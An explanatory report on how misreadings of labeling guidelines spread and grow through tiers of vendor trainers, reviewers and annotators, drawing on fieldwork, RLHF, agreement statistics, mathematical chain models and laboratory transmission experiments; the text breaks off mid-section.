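# How errors and biases pass through chains of annotator training in data labeling

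## How labeling instructions reach the people and models that apply them

Data labeling, or data annotation, means attaching judgments to raw material so that developers can use it to train or test an AI system. An annotator may draw a box around a pedestrian, mark a sentence as hate speech, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators work from written instructions called the guideline. In a small research project, the person who writes the guideline often trains the annotators and checks their work. Commercial labeling puts more people between the guideline writer and the annotators. A client writes the guideline, a labeling company (the vendor) supplies the workforce, and the vendor's trainers, team leads and reviewers explain the task and correct the results.

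Each level in such an organization is a tier. A training chain is a sequence of tiers in which each tier learns the task at least partly from the one before. Annotators at the end of a long chain know the guideline partly through other people's explanations of it. If one explanation is slightly wrong, the labels may be wrong too, and so may any model trained on them. These errors might shrink, persist, or grow as they pass down the chain.

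### The tiers of a typical chain

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports fieldwork from 2019 at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. For one project in Sofia, a client sent a PDF with step-by-step instructions and example pictures for marking damage on cars. The company's founder explained it in English. An annotator who acted as go-between translated the explanation into Arabic for colleagues with little English, watched them try the task, answered later questions in a Slack channel and reviewed the pictures every day. In Buenos Aires, a reviewer said that annotators brought doubts to a reviewer, who passed them to the team leader, then they went to the quality assurance (QA) analyst and finally to the client's contact person. Miceli and colleagues found that hardly anyone documented these steps.

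*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar hierarchy at two annotation centres in India in 2022. Entry-level annotators were at the bottom, followed by quality checkers, assistant team leads, team leads, and managers who dealt with the client. Many of the leads and managers who interpreted instructions for newcomers had started as annotators themselves. Even a modest project can have several tiers of checking. A vendor's team of 24 put every annotation in *StarFlow* (2025), a dataset of workflow diagrams, through at least three review stages.

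### One line on its way down

The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how an instruction's meaning can shift along the way. A client building a chatbot writes a guideline for labeling the chatbot's answers. One line of the guideline is "flag medical advice that could cause harm".

The people who wrote the line for the client intend it to be read broadly. They would flag a wrong dose of a painkiller, and also an answer that recommends honey and rest for a child with a fever and a stiff neck, because a parent who follows it may delay urgent care by hours. The line does not say that it covers the second case, and its writers may not notice the omission because they apply the broad reading without thinking. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, a survey of how dataset builders control quality,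 warn that experts who test a guideline on themselves may rely on implicit knowledge that other annotators lack.

At the vendor, a trainer illustrates the instruction with an answer that recommends three times the safe dose of a painkiller. The example is correct, but several trainees conclude from it that the instruction applies only to doses.

During practice, one trainee asks in the team chat about an answer on vitamin D. The team lead replies, "Vitamins: flag it whenever there's a dose." The team now flags correct doses as well, so the reply has broadened the rule. Annotators who join a month later never see the message, so they follow a different rule from the rest of the team. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends written guidelines as the main training tool because they give everyone the same training whenever they join and provide a dated record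 of the guidance.

Before live work begins, the vendor screens the trainees with gold items, which have labels fixed in advance. If the vendor picked mostly clear cases about drug doses, a trainee with the narrow reading gets full marks. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Two of them stressed that gold labels will systematically miss problems if they do not represent the underlying concept.

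Once live work starts, an annotator flags the honey answer. A reviewer who also learned the rule from the painkiller example removes the flag and comments, "Home remedies aren't medical advice." The annotator was right to flag it but now stops flagging such answers. The correction narrows the rule again, now with a reviewer's authority. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that the Indian centres recorded every verdict a quality checker changed as an error by the original annotator and counted it toward that person's accuracy rate. Such a rate measures how well annotators match their reviewer, so it will rise as they adopt the reviewer's mistakes. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) also cautions that reviewers' prior beliefs can lead them to accept wrong labels or reject acceptable ones.

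### From labels to models

The labels then go to the client, who may use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a language model on people's judgments. Typically, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B is usually modeled as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, annotators are expected to split evenly, and if A scores two points higher, about 88% are expected to choose it. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers thus use the reward model's scores in place of annotators' judgments for a vast number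 of answers that nobody has labeled. If the vendor's staff treat home remedies as harmless when they compare answers, the reward model will tend to give high scores to answers that recommend them, and the chatbot will recommend them more often. Commercial developers depend on such work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, quotes Anthropic's statement that workers on outside platforms select preferred outputs to train its models.

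Developers can also use labels to train an AI grader, a model that labels or scores outputs or checks human annotators' work, or they can put the guideline straight into a model's prompt. Prompting bypasses the trainers and team leads, so the model gets nothing they would have added. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, using GPT-4o and a guideline for marking disease names in medical abstracts. They scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right names and penalizes marking wrong ones. A short task description scored 0.36 and the full guideline 0.46. The score rose to 0.50 when a model revised the guideline after comparing its labels with gold labels, and to 0.58 when a human expert made the revisions. The scores are dated because GPT-4o is several generations old, but the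 gain from revision is still informative because the revisions put into writing the kind of correction that human trainees receive in person. Kim and colleagues conclude that the need for training is a sign of gaps in the guideline.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how often annotators give the same item the same label. Accuracy is how often labels match the ones the guideline's authors would give after careful judgment. A vendor can compute agreement whenever two people label the same items, but measuring accuracy takes the authors' time, so most projects track agreement.

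The simplest version is a percentage, which misleads when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two of the fictional vendor's annotators, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 answers, none of which are about vitamins.

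| | Ben flags | Ben does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana flags | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ana does not flag | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 96 answers, so p_o is 0.96. Each flags 10% of the answers, so by chance they would be expected to both flag 1% and both pass 81%, which makes p_e 0.82. Kappa is 0.14 / 0.18, or about 0.78. If each had flagged only two answers, with none in common, they would still have agreed on 96, but kappa would have been just below zero. A kappa of 0.78 counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale, though Klie and colleagues point out that such cut-offs are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation.

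Now the client's authors label the same 100 answers and flag 20, made up of the 12 that Ana or Ben flagged and 8 home remedies that neither did. Ana and Ben are each 90% accurate, but each missed half of the harmful answers. The table shows no sign of the 8 home remedies, so a supervisor who settles the four disputes will find four more harmful answers but have no reason to open those eight.

The four disputes look like random error, with different people making slips on different items. Adding a few annotators and taking a majority vote would remove most of them. The eight home remedies are a systematic error, which goes in the same direction across items or annotators, so averaging does not remove it. More training may even make it harder to detect. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement, which could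 happen whether or not the trainer's reading was right. According to *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for labels from people and models, AI graders that share a model family, training data or prompts tend to make similar errors, so their agreement may reflect either correct labels or a shared bias.

Systematic errors can also do more damage than their number suggests. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) includes a simulated drug study in which the true treatment effect was 1.0. Labels with random errors gave an estimate of about 0.62, which was too small but in the right direction. Two other simulated annotators were more accurate but made systematic errors, and their labels distorted the estimate more. The simulation tested statistical estimates and did not train a model, so it shows only that an error rate alone is a poor measure of harm.

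### Copied, growing and corrected errors, and deliberate changes

Guideline drift occurs when annotators change how they apply a guideline and the people who wrote it did not decide on the change. Some writers use "drift" more broadly. Klie and colleagues count any change in labeling over time, including one that follows a revision of the guideline. To distinguish drift from other events, suppose the reviewer who dismissed home remedies becomes a trainer and, in a batch with 20 harmful answers, misses the 8 that involve home remedies.

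If the trainees miss the same 8 answers, they have copied the error unchanged. If they infer that only drugs count, and so also miss 4 answers about dangerous diets, the error has grown to 12. If a gold item about honey and fever reveals the mistake and they miss only 1, the chain has corrected most of it. If the client instead sends home remedies to another team and removes them from the guideline, the trainees leave the same 8 answers unflagged, and all 8 labels are accurate.

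A copied error and a deliberate change to the guideline produce identical labels, and only a record of which guideline version was in force can separate them. The version control proposed in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) could provide that record. A copied error is also easy to overlook because successive groups of annotators give consistent results. An error that grows from one group to the next leaves a visible difference between them, and mathematical models can help estimate how fast it can grow over several tiers.

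It is also hard to tell from a label how a mistake arose. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, observe that annotators normally record a label without the part of the guideline that led them to it, so nobody can check whether they followed the guideline or their own internalized criteria. They propose that annotators instead pick the relevant guideline definition, which a fixed table then converts into a label.

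Some departures from a standard label are not errors. Two careful nurses may disagree about whether "wait a day and see" could cause harm. Harvey and colleagues separate annotators' mistakes from cases where the instructions are too thin, the item contains too little information, the answer depends on personal values, or the wrong kind of person (or a machine) is judging. Retraining makes sense for the mistakes, but it cannot supply information that the item lacks. Whether a departure counts as an error also depends on the project's purpose. Ruggeri and colleagues distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which everyone is asked to apply one shared reading, from descriptive annotation, which collects annotators' own views. Guideline drift is a failure in a prescriptive project, but in a descriptive project, a training chain that makes everyone agree destroys the information the client was paying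 for. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which collected judgments on chatbot answers through a vendor, noted that aiming for absolute agreement could add the researchers' own biases.

### Which links researchers have studied

Researchers have measured single links in the chain. In *Quality Assured* (2024), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues had four annotation companies outline surgical instruments in video frames, and collected the labels from before and after each company's internal review. They also varied the instructions, from 168 words of text to 961 words with pictures. With the more detailed instructions, review left the median quality score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Improving the instructions helped far more than review did. Reviewers at these companies often train the annotators they check, so the two groups may have shared blind spots, but the study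 did not test that explanation. Outlining an instrument is also a more clear-cut task than judging whether advice is harmful.

Other researchers, including Kim and colleagues, have tested the link from written guidelines to AI annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the link from AI suggestions to human annotators by giving crowdworkers lists of suggested labels. The fieldwork in Argentina, Bulgaria and India described whole companies but did not measure how labels changed between tiers.

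*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering a full chain. It draws on interviews with 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes, spanning the automotive supply chain from annotation firm to carmaker. The experts described 18 recurring types of error, including ambiguous instructions, misaligned hand-offs between organizations and a missing feedback loop. One quality expert said mistakes "get repeated" because of the missing feedback loop. The findings rest on the experts' recollections, and the study did not compare labels between tiers of the supply chain.

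A search of research preprints in late 2026 found no study that follows one guideline through every tier of a commercial chain and measures the labels at each tier. Limited access is one likely reason. The client in the car-damage project considered its label definitions a strategic advantage and asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish them. Confidentiality agreements kept Rädsch and colleagues from naming the four companies.

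## What mathematical models predict about error across tiers

A mathematical model of a training chain assigns each tier an error rate and calculates which labels the bottom tier produces. The figures in the examples below are invented unless a source is named, but the models are still useful for finding which features of a chain make errors grow and which limit them.

### Error rates multiplied along a chain

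A confusion matrix is a table that shows how likely an annotator is to assign each possible label, given the correct one. Suppose a client has decided which of 1,000 kinds of chatbot answer are harmful and which are fine. The vendor's trainer has a 95% chance of learning each decision correctly, the team lead has the same chance of correctly learning the trainer's version, and so on down the chain. Every tier then has the same matrix, with a probability of 0.95 that a label stays the same and 0.05 that it flips. Multiplying the matrices gives the error rates for the whole chain.

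With only two labels, a second flip on the same kind of answer undoes the first. A label is therefore correct at the bottom if it has flipped an even number of times, and accuracy after k tiers is

(1 + 0.9^k) / 2

where 0.9 is 0.95 minus 0.05. Accuracy is 90.5% after two tiers and 86.5% after three. In a very long chain it approaches 50%, which is what a coin toss would achieve.

Flips in a real chain are unlikely to be equally common in both directions. If a trainer illustrates "medical advice that could cause harm" only with overdoses, trainees will miss many other harmful answers but wrongly flag few fine ones. Suppose each tier loses 10% of the "harmful" labels it receives and wrongly turns 2% of the "fine" labels into "harmful". If s is the share of answers one tier labels harmful, the share at the next tier is 0.9s + 0.02(1 − s). Starting from 50%, the share falls to 46%, then 42%,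 then 39%.

| Tiers | Accuracy when 5% of each label flips | "Harmful" share with lopsided errors, starting at 50% | "Harmful" share with lopsided errors, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 86% | 39% | 9% |
| 5 | 80% | 34% | 11% |
| 10 | 67% | 26% | 13% |
| No limit | 50% | 17% | 17% |

Both lopsided chains end at 17%, because at that share the number of "harmful" labels lost at each tier equals the number of "fine" labels converted to "harmful". *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) derives the general formulas for two languages that pass from learner to learner. The long-run share is gain / (gain + loss), here 0.02 / 0.12, and each tier multiplies the remaining distance to that share by 1 − gain − loss, here 0.88. The starting share does not appear in the first formula, so it eventually has no effect on how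 many answers the chain flags.

After three tiers, the lopsided chain that starts at 50% is about 84% accurate, not much worse than the even-handed one. But it mislabels 27% of the harmful answers and only 5% of the fine ones. A client who knew only the two accuracy figures could not tell that one set of labels is noisy and the other lenient.

If each tier leaves 0.88 of the distance to the chain's long-run share, halving that distance takes between five and six tiers. A vendor may have fewer tiers, but chains lengthen over time. Many leads at the Indian centres that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied had started as annotators, so each generation of staff can add links.

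### Learners who fill gaps with their own expectations

A confusion matrix gives the rate of mistakes without explaining them. Griffiths and Kalish derived the rates from what learners expect before their training begins. In their model a learner chooses between hypotheses, which in labeling would be readings of the guideline. Take two readings of the medical-advice line, the broad one that its authors intended and a narrow one that covers only doses. The learner begins with a prior, which is a probability for each reading before any examples arrive. The prior stands for everything that makes a reading easy to adopt, including experience on other projects and the limits of memory. The learner then sees items that the previous learner labeled, and applies Bayes' rule:

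P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a reading, d is the set of labeled examples, and P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the reading after the learner has seen the examples. Suppose the learner samples from the posterior, so a reading with a posterior of 70% is adopted 70% of the time. The learner then labels new items according to the adopted reading, and the next learner trains only on those labeled items.

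Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of each reading in such a chain converges to its prior probability. If a tier's members already hold the two readings in the proportions of the prior, their labels will have the frequencies that new learners expect. Averaged over those labels, the new learners' posteriors equal their prior, so the next tier holds the readings in the same proportions. The standard theory of such chains implies that they approach this stable point from any starting proportions, as long as learners can move from any reading to any other.

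One of Griffiths and Kalish's worked examples shows how quickly a chain of learners moves toward the prior. The prior favors one hypothesis by 60% to 40%, the two hypotheses agree on half of all items, learners mislabel 5% of items by accident, and each learner sees a single labeled item. If the favored hypothesis is the narrow reading and the trainer holds the broad one, the probability that a learner holds the narrow reading is 36% for the first person the trainer teaches, 50% for the second in line and 56% for the third, and it approaches 60% further down the chain. Giving each learner more examples slows the change, but the probability still approaches 60%.

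If learners always choose the reading with the highest posterior, the narrow reading ends up with a probability of 95% instead of 60% at the same settings, and the third learner already holds it with a probability of 87%. Half of the items fit both readings equally well, and every learner who sees one of those now picks the narrow reading. The strength of the preference hardly matters, since a prior of 51% for the narrow reading also leads to 95%. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews a larger model in which the strength of the learners' bias also made no difference to the result, and smaller amounts of training data amplified the bias more. If annotators settle on the most plausible reading and apply it consistently, as these learners do, short training on a few examples could turn a slight shared preference into a nearly universal rule.

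The convergence theorem requires all learners to have the same prior and learn in the same way. They must also know how a reading translates into labels, including how often slips occur. Each must learn only from the previous learner's output or, in a version for large populations, from a randomly chosen member of the current population. A vendor's staff don't share a prior when a nurse and a programmer bring different expectations to the same task, and they aren't learning only from each other when someone opens the guideline.

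Whether annotators open the guideline themselves matters a great deal, because it gives them evidence from outside the chain. Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, explain that chains no longer converge to the prior once learners also receive such evidence. They describe Beppu and Griffiths's earlier analysis of two extreme cases. If predecessors pass on only examples, and learners cannot tell these from original data, people at the end of the chain do no better than someone who saw only their own share of original data. If predecessors pass on their complete beliefs, including how confident they are in each hypothesis, learners eventually reach the correct one, however little original data each of them sees. Whalen and colleagues modeled a case in between, where each learner passes on one complete set of labels without saying how confident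 they are. Accuracy improved for a few generations and then levelled off, sometimes short of the correct rule.

A team lead who hands over 50 labeled answers passes on less information than one who adds, "I'm not sure about home remedies, because the guideline doesn't mention them." With that note, a newcomer knows to give little weight to the lead's labels on home remedies and to ask the client about them.

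The choice of items can also influence which reading survives. The original theorem assumes that the items carry no hint about the right hypothesis. *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) drops that assumption, and the chain then settles approximately on the beliefs that learners would form from only their prior and the unlabeled items. Trainees whose practice set consists almost entirely of questions about drug doses may conclude that the rule concerns doses, even if every label is correct. A more varied practice set would push the chain away from that conclusion.

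### Partial correction by the guideline's authors

A simpler model tracks a single number, the bias, which is how far a tier's labels lean in one direction. Say that a team with a bias of 3 points flags 3 percentage points fewer answers than the authors would. Each tier learns partly from the tier above and partly from examples that the authors labeled themselves. If a is the weight of the authors' examples and d is the new bias that each tier adds, then

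bias next = (1 − a) × bias + d

If d is 3 points and the authors provide no examples, a is 0 and the bias rises by 3 points per tier without limit, though in practice it stops rising when a team has no more answers to leave unflagged. If a is 0.25, the bias is 3 points at the first tier, 5.25 at the second and 6.9 at the third. It levels off at d / a, or 12 points, where the authors' examples remove as much bias as each tier adds.

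Any positive weight therefore limits how far the bias can grow, but the limit may be too high to help. The bias can reach 60 points at a weight of 0.05 and 6 points at a weight of 0.5. In the formula, each tier adds its own distortion after seeing the authors' examples. If the examples come last and reduce the new distortion as well, the limit at a weight of 0.25 drops from 12 points to 9.

The weight a has to be present at every tier to keep the bias down. Suppose the authors visit a chain that has drifted by 12 points, retrain one tier well enough to halve the bias, and never return. Two tiers later, the bias is back at 12 points. Examples that the vendor's reviewers labeled do not count toward a, because the reviewers learned from the same chain and their examples carry its bias.

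### Shared errors and the limits of voting

Suppose five annotators label every item, the majority label counts, and each annotator is wrong on 20% of items. If their mistakes are independent, at least three of the five will be wrong on only about 6% of items. If they all learned the same misreading and are wrong on the same items, the majority is wrong on 20%, and adding 50 more annotators from the same training session would not lower that rate.

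Survey statisticians measure partial overlap of this kind with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of labels from each team, and r is the correlation between errors in two labels from the same team. At r = 0, teammates' errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they are identical. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would estimate an average, such as the share of harmful answers, with the same precision.

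Suppose 20 teams produce 500 labels each and r is 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or 10.98, so the 10,000 labels carry as much information as about 911 independent labels. If each team produces 1,000 labels instead, that figure rises only to 953, because a team can never contribute more information than 1 / r independent labels, here 50. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 40 teams raises the figure from 911 to 1,672.

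AI graders' errors can overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes, or "effective votes". Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, and its best single member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators on the same dataset had 5.8 effective votes.

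Kohli also tried weighting the models' votes by accuracy and using a standard algorithm that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, but these more sophisticated methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. In a training chain, an algorithm that infers reliability from agreement could even increase errors, because it would give more weight to the many annotators who share a trainer's mistake than to the few who do not.

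*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Their ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and their three votes were worth only 1.4. Their majority vote was still 93% accurate, so a panel with a low effective number of votes can usually be right, but agreement among its judges adds little to the evidence from one of them. The paper also found that when only a small group of judges shares an error, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable, so the average alone can be misleading. The same could happen in a vendor's workforce if two or three teams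 share a trainer.

These judges did not train one another, so the studies provide no estimate of r for a human training chain. The design effect is also limited to errors that differ between teams. If all 20 teams learned the same misreading, their labels would be biased by the same amount, and r may be close to zero. The formula would then give a large effective sample size even though the average label is wrong.

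### Chains that branch

Training usually fans out, with one trainer teaching several team leads and each lead teaching a dozen annotators. Mathematicians have studied a similar arrangement called "broadcasting on trees". A yes/no signal starts at the top of a tree, and each link flips it with probability δ, independently of the other links. They ask whether someone who sees the entire bottom row can guess the original signal better than chance, however deep the tree.

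The answer depends on the branching number b, roughly the number of people each person trains. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, restate the established result that the signal remains recoverable if

(1 − 2δ)² × b > 1

and fades away if the left side is below 1. With 5% errors per link, (1 − 2δ)² is 0.81, so two trainees per person are enough. With 30% errors it is 0.16, and each person must train at least seven. In a single line b is 1, and any error rate above zero eventually destroys the signal, as in the chain of confusion matrices. *Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials* (2021) adds that simply counting the votes in the bottom row works above this threshold and fails below it. For yes/no signals with equal error rates in both directions, no cleverer method can succeed below it either, according to *Robust Reconstruction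 on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026).

Learning from several people can protect a signal even better. Makur and colleagues also analyzed networks in which each person hears from several members of the tier above and adopts the majority version. With three sources per person and large enough tiers, the signal survives at any depth if the error rate per link is below 1/6. At 5% per link, their equations imply that the share of people with the wrong version settles near 1%, while in a single line it climbs toward 50%. A vendor could imitate this by having newcomers compare three leads' explanations.

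All of these results assume that errors are independent, and the protection disappears when they are not. If three leads learned the narrow reading from the same trainer, a newcomer who compares their explanations will find that all three agree.

Comparing teams runs into the same problem. Suppose two teams share a trainer whose misreading lowers the share of flagged answers by 8 points. One team's lead lowers it by another 3 points, and the other team's lead raises it by 1. The teams are then 11 and 7 points too low, and a supervisor who compares them finds a difference of 4. The trainer's 8 points have cancelled out. In general, if u is the bias that both branches inherited and v and w are the biases that arose on each branch separately, the comparison gives

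(u + v) − (u + w) = v − w

Comparing two branches reveals only errors that arose below the point where they split and that differ between them. Branches that split higher up can reveal errors from more tiers. For example, comparing two vendors that each learned directly from the client can reveal errors made by either vendor's trainers, but not an omission in the client's guideline. Adding more branches under the same trainer does not reveal that trainer's error, since the average of 50 such teams still contains the full 8 points. Measuring an inherited error requires labels from above the point where it arose. For a trainer's error, these are labels made by the people who wrote the guideline.

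The inherited error cancels completely only if both branches receive it in full. If one team also studies the authors' examples and gives them a weight of 0.25, the trainer's 8-point error shrinks to 6 points in that team, and the comparison between the teams includes the 2-point difference.

### Where real chains depart from the models

The models above mostly give every item the same chance of error. But annotators seldom confuse an overdose with sound advice, and most of their errors fall on borderline answers. If a fifth of answers are borderline, each tier flips 25% of those, and nobody mislabels the rest, the average error rate per tier is still 5%. Accuracy after three tiers is then 91%, rather than the 86.5% the simple formula predicts, and it can never fall below 90%. But this overall figure hides a drop to 56% accuracy on the borderline answers.

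Item difficulty does not explain all clustering of errors, at least among AI graders. When Kohli grouped items by how much human annotators disagreed about them, this measure of difficulty accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 14% with finer groups. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between the strongest models' errors almost unchanged on one of two datasets. Some shared errors fall on items that look easy, so sending only the visibly hard items to an expert would miss them.

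Written guidelines are the biggest reason to expect less decay than the simple chains predict. Every tier can reread the original text, which acts like a positive value of a in the correction formula. Rädsch and colleagues found that better instructions improved labels far more than internal review did, which is consistent with this because instructions come from the top of the chain and reviewers are part of it. But rereading the guidelines corrects errors only on topics they cover, and the medical-advice line does not mention home remedies. The weight a may therefore be high for overdoses and close to zero for home remedies, and a single average would hide that bias about home remedies can grow unchecked.

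The correction formula also assumes that every tier adds bias in the same direction. If each tier instead adds 3 points up or down at random, the typical bias after four uncorrected tiers is about 6 points rather than 12. Opposite biases, like those from the fictional vendor's painkiller example and vitamin message, can cancel in the totals while the individual labels stay wrong. Suppose a batch contains 20 harmful answers, and a team misses 8 that involve home remedies and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones that recommend a correct dose of vitamin D. The team flags 20 answers, as many as the authors would, but 16 of its labels are wrong.

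## Laboratory experiments in which people learn a coding rule from one another

Psychologists can build training chains in the laboratory, where they know the original rule and can compare every learner's answers with it. The usual design is the transmission chain, in which one participant's answers become the next participant's training material. If Griffiths and Kalish's theorem holds for people, such a chain should lose its starting rule and move toward what its members expected beforehand. In other experiments, most from the 1970s, observers used a written guideline to record children's behavior. They learned from a trainer or a partner rather than in long chains, but their task was much closer to commercial labeling.

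### Chains that replaced their original rule

In an experiment at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, 288 psychology students in 32 chains of nine learned to predict the height of a red bar from the width of a blue one. The first student in each chain practiced on 50 pairs of bars chosen by the researchers, then predicted heights for 50 widths without feedback. Each later student trained on the previous student's predictions as if they were correct. Eight chains began with the rule "wider means taller", eight with the opposite rule, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs.

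By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on "wider means taller", most after only a few students. The researchers had predicted this because earlier research had shown that people find this rule the easiest to learn. The eight chains that began with the opposite rule are the most worrying for a labeling company. That rule is just as simple, and in all eight chains at least one student learned it clearly and passed it on, but only two chains still followed it at the end. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025) compares this result with the way AI systems drift when each one works from another's output.

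In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) used a task that looks more like labeling. They drew eight amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. A "species" was any four of the eight, so there were 70 possible species. Only six of the 70 depend on a single feature, such as a black nucleus. The others require two or three features, or a simple rule with an exception. Participants saw a few members of a species and chose the four amoebae they thought belonged to it. The computer then took the next examples from those four, and each chain continued with the same participant for ten rounds.

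When participants saw two examples per round, one-feature rules became the most common within two or three rounds, whatever rule the chain had started with. Their share settled near 69%, the researchers' estimate of people's initial preference for such rules. With three examples, the change was much slower, and the share was still rising after ten rounds. The third example cut the number of possible species from 15 to five, leaving participants less room to follow their own preferences.

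These results fit the theory closely, but some of that fit is expected because the researchers estimated people's preferences partly from the same choices that made up the chains. They also excluded 48 of the 117 participants in the two-example experiment because their answers looked random. A labeling company may fail to spot such people, and their answers would add noise to the chain.

### One learner or many

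Ferdinand and Perfors (2020), in *The evolution of category systems within and between learners*, compared chains that ran from person to person with chains within one person, which exclude differences between people. Participants learned which of two invented names applied to each of ten seashells ranging from dark to light gray. The first set of names was random, so the name changed about five times along the scale. After 30 practice trials, participants named all ten shells from memory. In 45 chains, a new person then learned those names, and in 90 others they went back to the same person, who did not know where they came from. A chain stopped when two successive rounds produced identical names, and single-person chains ran for at most eight rounds.

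Both kinds of chain simplified the names, but the chains between people simplified them more. Among the chains that had settled within eight rounds, 34 of the 40 between people ended with a single dividing line, with one name for darker shells and the other for lighter ones. Only 44 of the 79 single-person chains did so, and most of the rest kept two or three dividing lines. In a repeat of the experiment with blue and purple shells, 36 of 42 chains between people and 49 of 74 single-person chains ended with a single dividing line. Another five of the chains between people ended with the same name for every shell.

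The simplification was quick. The 45 chains between people in the first experiment had 207 participants, or fewer than five per chain on average. A rule that matched across two rounds might not have lasted, but a commercial training chain may not be much longer than five people.

Ferdinand and Perfors suggest that a rule survives a chain only if it makes sense to everyone in it, and that simple rules are more likely to do so. They add that a person with unusually strong expectations can distort what reaches everyone later in the chain. Other differences between the two kinds of chain could also have contributed. Someone who repeats the task eight times gets more practice, may remember earlier rounds and may get tired.

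Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2008), in *Using category structures to test iterated learning as a method for identifying inductive biases*, had earlier found no such difference between chains within one person and chains between people on the amoeba type of task. Ferdinand and Perfors point out that participants in that experiment chose from a menu of complete rules, while theirs had to think of a rule themselves and then apply it from memory. A menu makes every option equally visible, including ones a learner would never have thought of. A written guideline could do the same for a newcomer if it listed the unintuitive cases.

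In the medical-advice example, the rule "flag wrong doses" has one dividing line, and the full rule adds a second by also covering home remedies that delay urgent care. The shell experiments suggest that a chain of people who learn only from examples would tend to drop the second part. However, the shells' original names were random, so participants lost nothing of value by simplifying them. An exception with a clear reason, such as a child needing a hospital, may be easier to remember.

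### Expectations that come from the world, the wording or the scale

Chains drift with familiar material as well as with unfamiliar shells and amoebae. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) taught people invented color words from labeled examples and asked them to label other colors. As the labels passed from person to person, the invented vocabularies took on patterns that recur across real languages.

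*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024), a review of experimental methods, reports that chains of people retelling written stories keep negative information better than positive information and favor details that fit a stereotype. Language models show many of these biases when they summarize the same stories. A guideline's list of dangerous answers might therefore survive retelling better than its list of acceptable ones, and trainees at the end of the chain would then flag too many answers.

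The response scale itself can add an error at every step. In *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup* (2026), participants passed on percentages describing a group's traits, and recorded each one by marking a point on a line. The percentages fell from generation to generation for both good and bad traits. The researchers then asked other people to mark percentages on the same line, with no groups and no chain. These people placed numbers below 50% too low, by as much as 6.5 points on average for numbers between 30% and 40%.

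Even a six-point error in one person's ratings can grow in a chain, because the next person starts from the lowered value and lowers it again. Bias grows the same way in the correction formula when the authors' examples have no weight. A vendor whose team leads teach severity ratings with a slider could have the same problem. The control experiment also shows that testing people individually can reveal such an error without building a chain.

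### Observers who shared a written code

Unlike the learners in the chains described so far, observers in research on children's behavior were given a written guideline. In the master's thesis *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wildman (1971) trained 16 students to record disruptive behavior in videotapes of nursery-school children. (The thesis cites work from 1973, so it is probably later than its stated date.) All 16 received a written code that defined nine kinds of behavior in great detail. For example, chewing gum counts as playing only if the child touches the gum, and a child who gets up to sharpen a pencil has 90 seconds before the observer records "out of chair".

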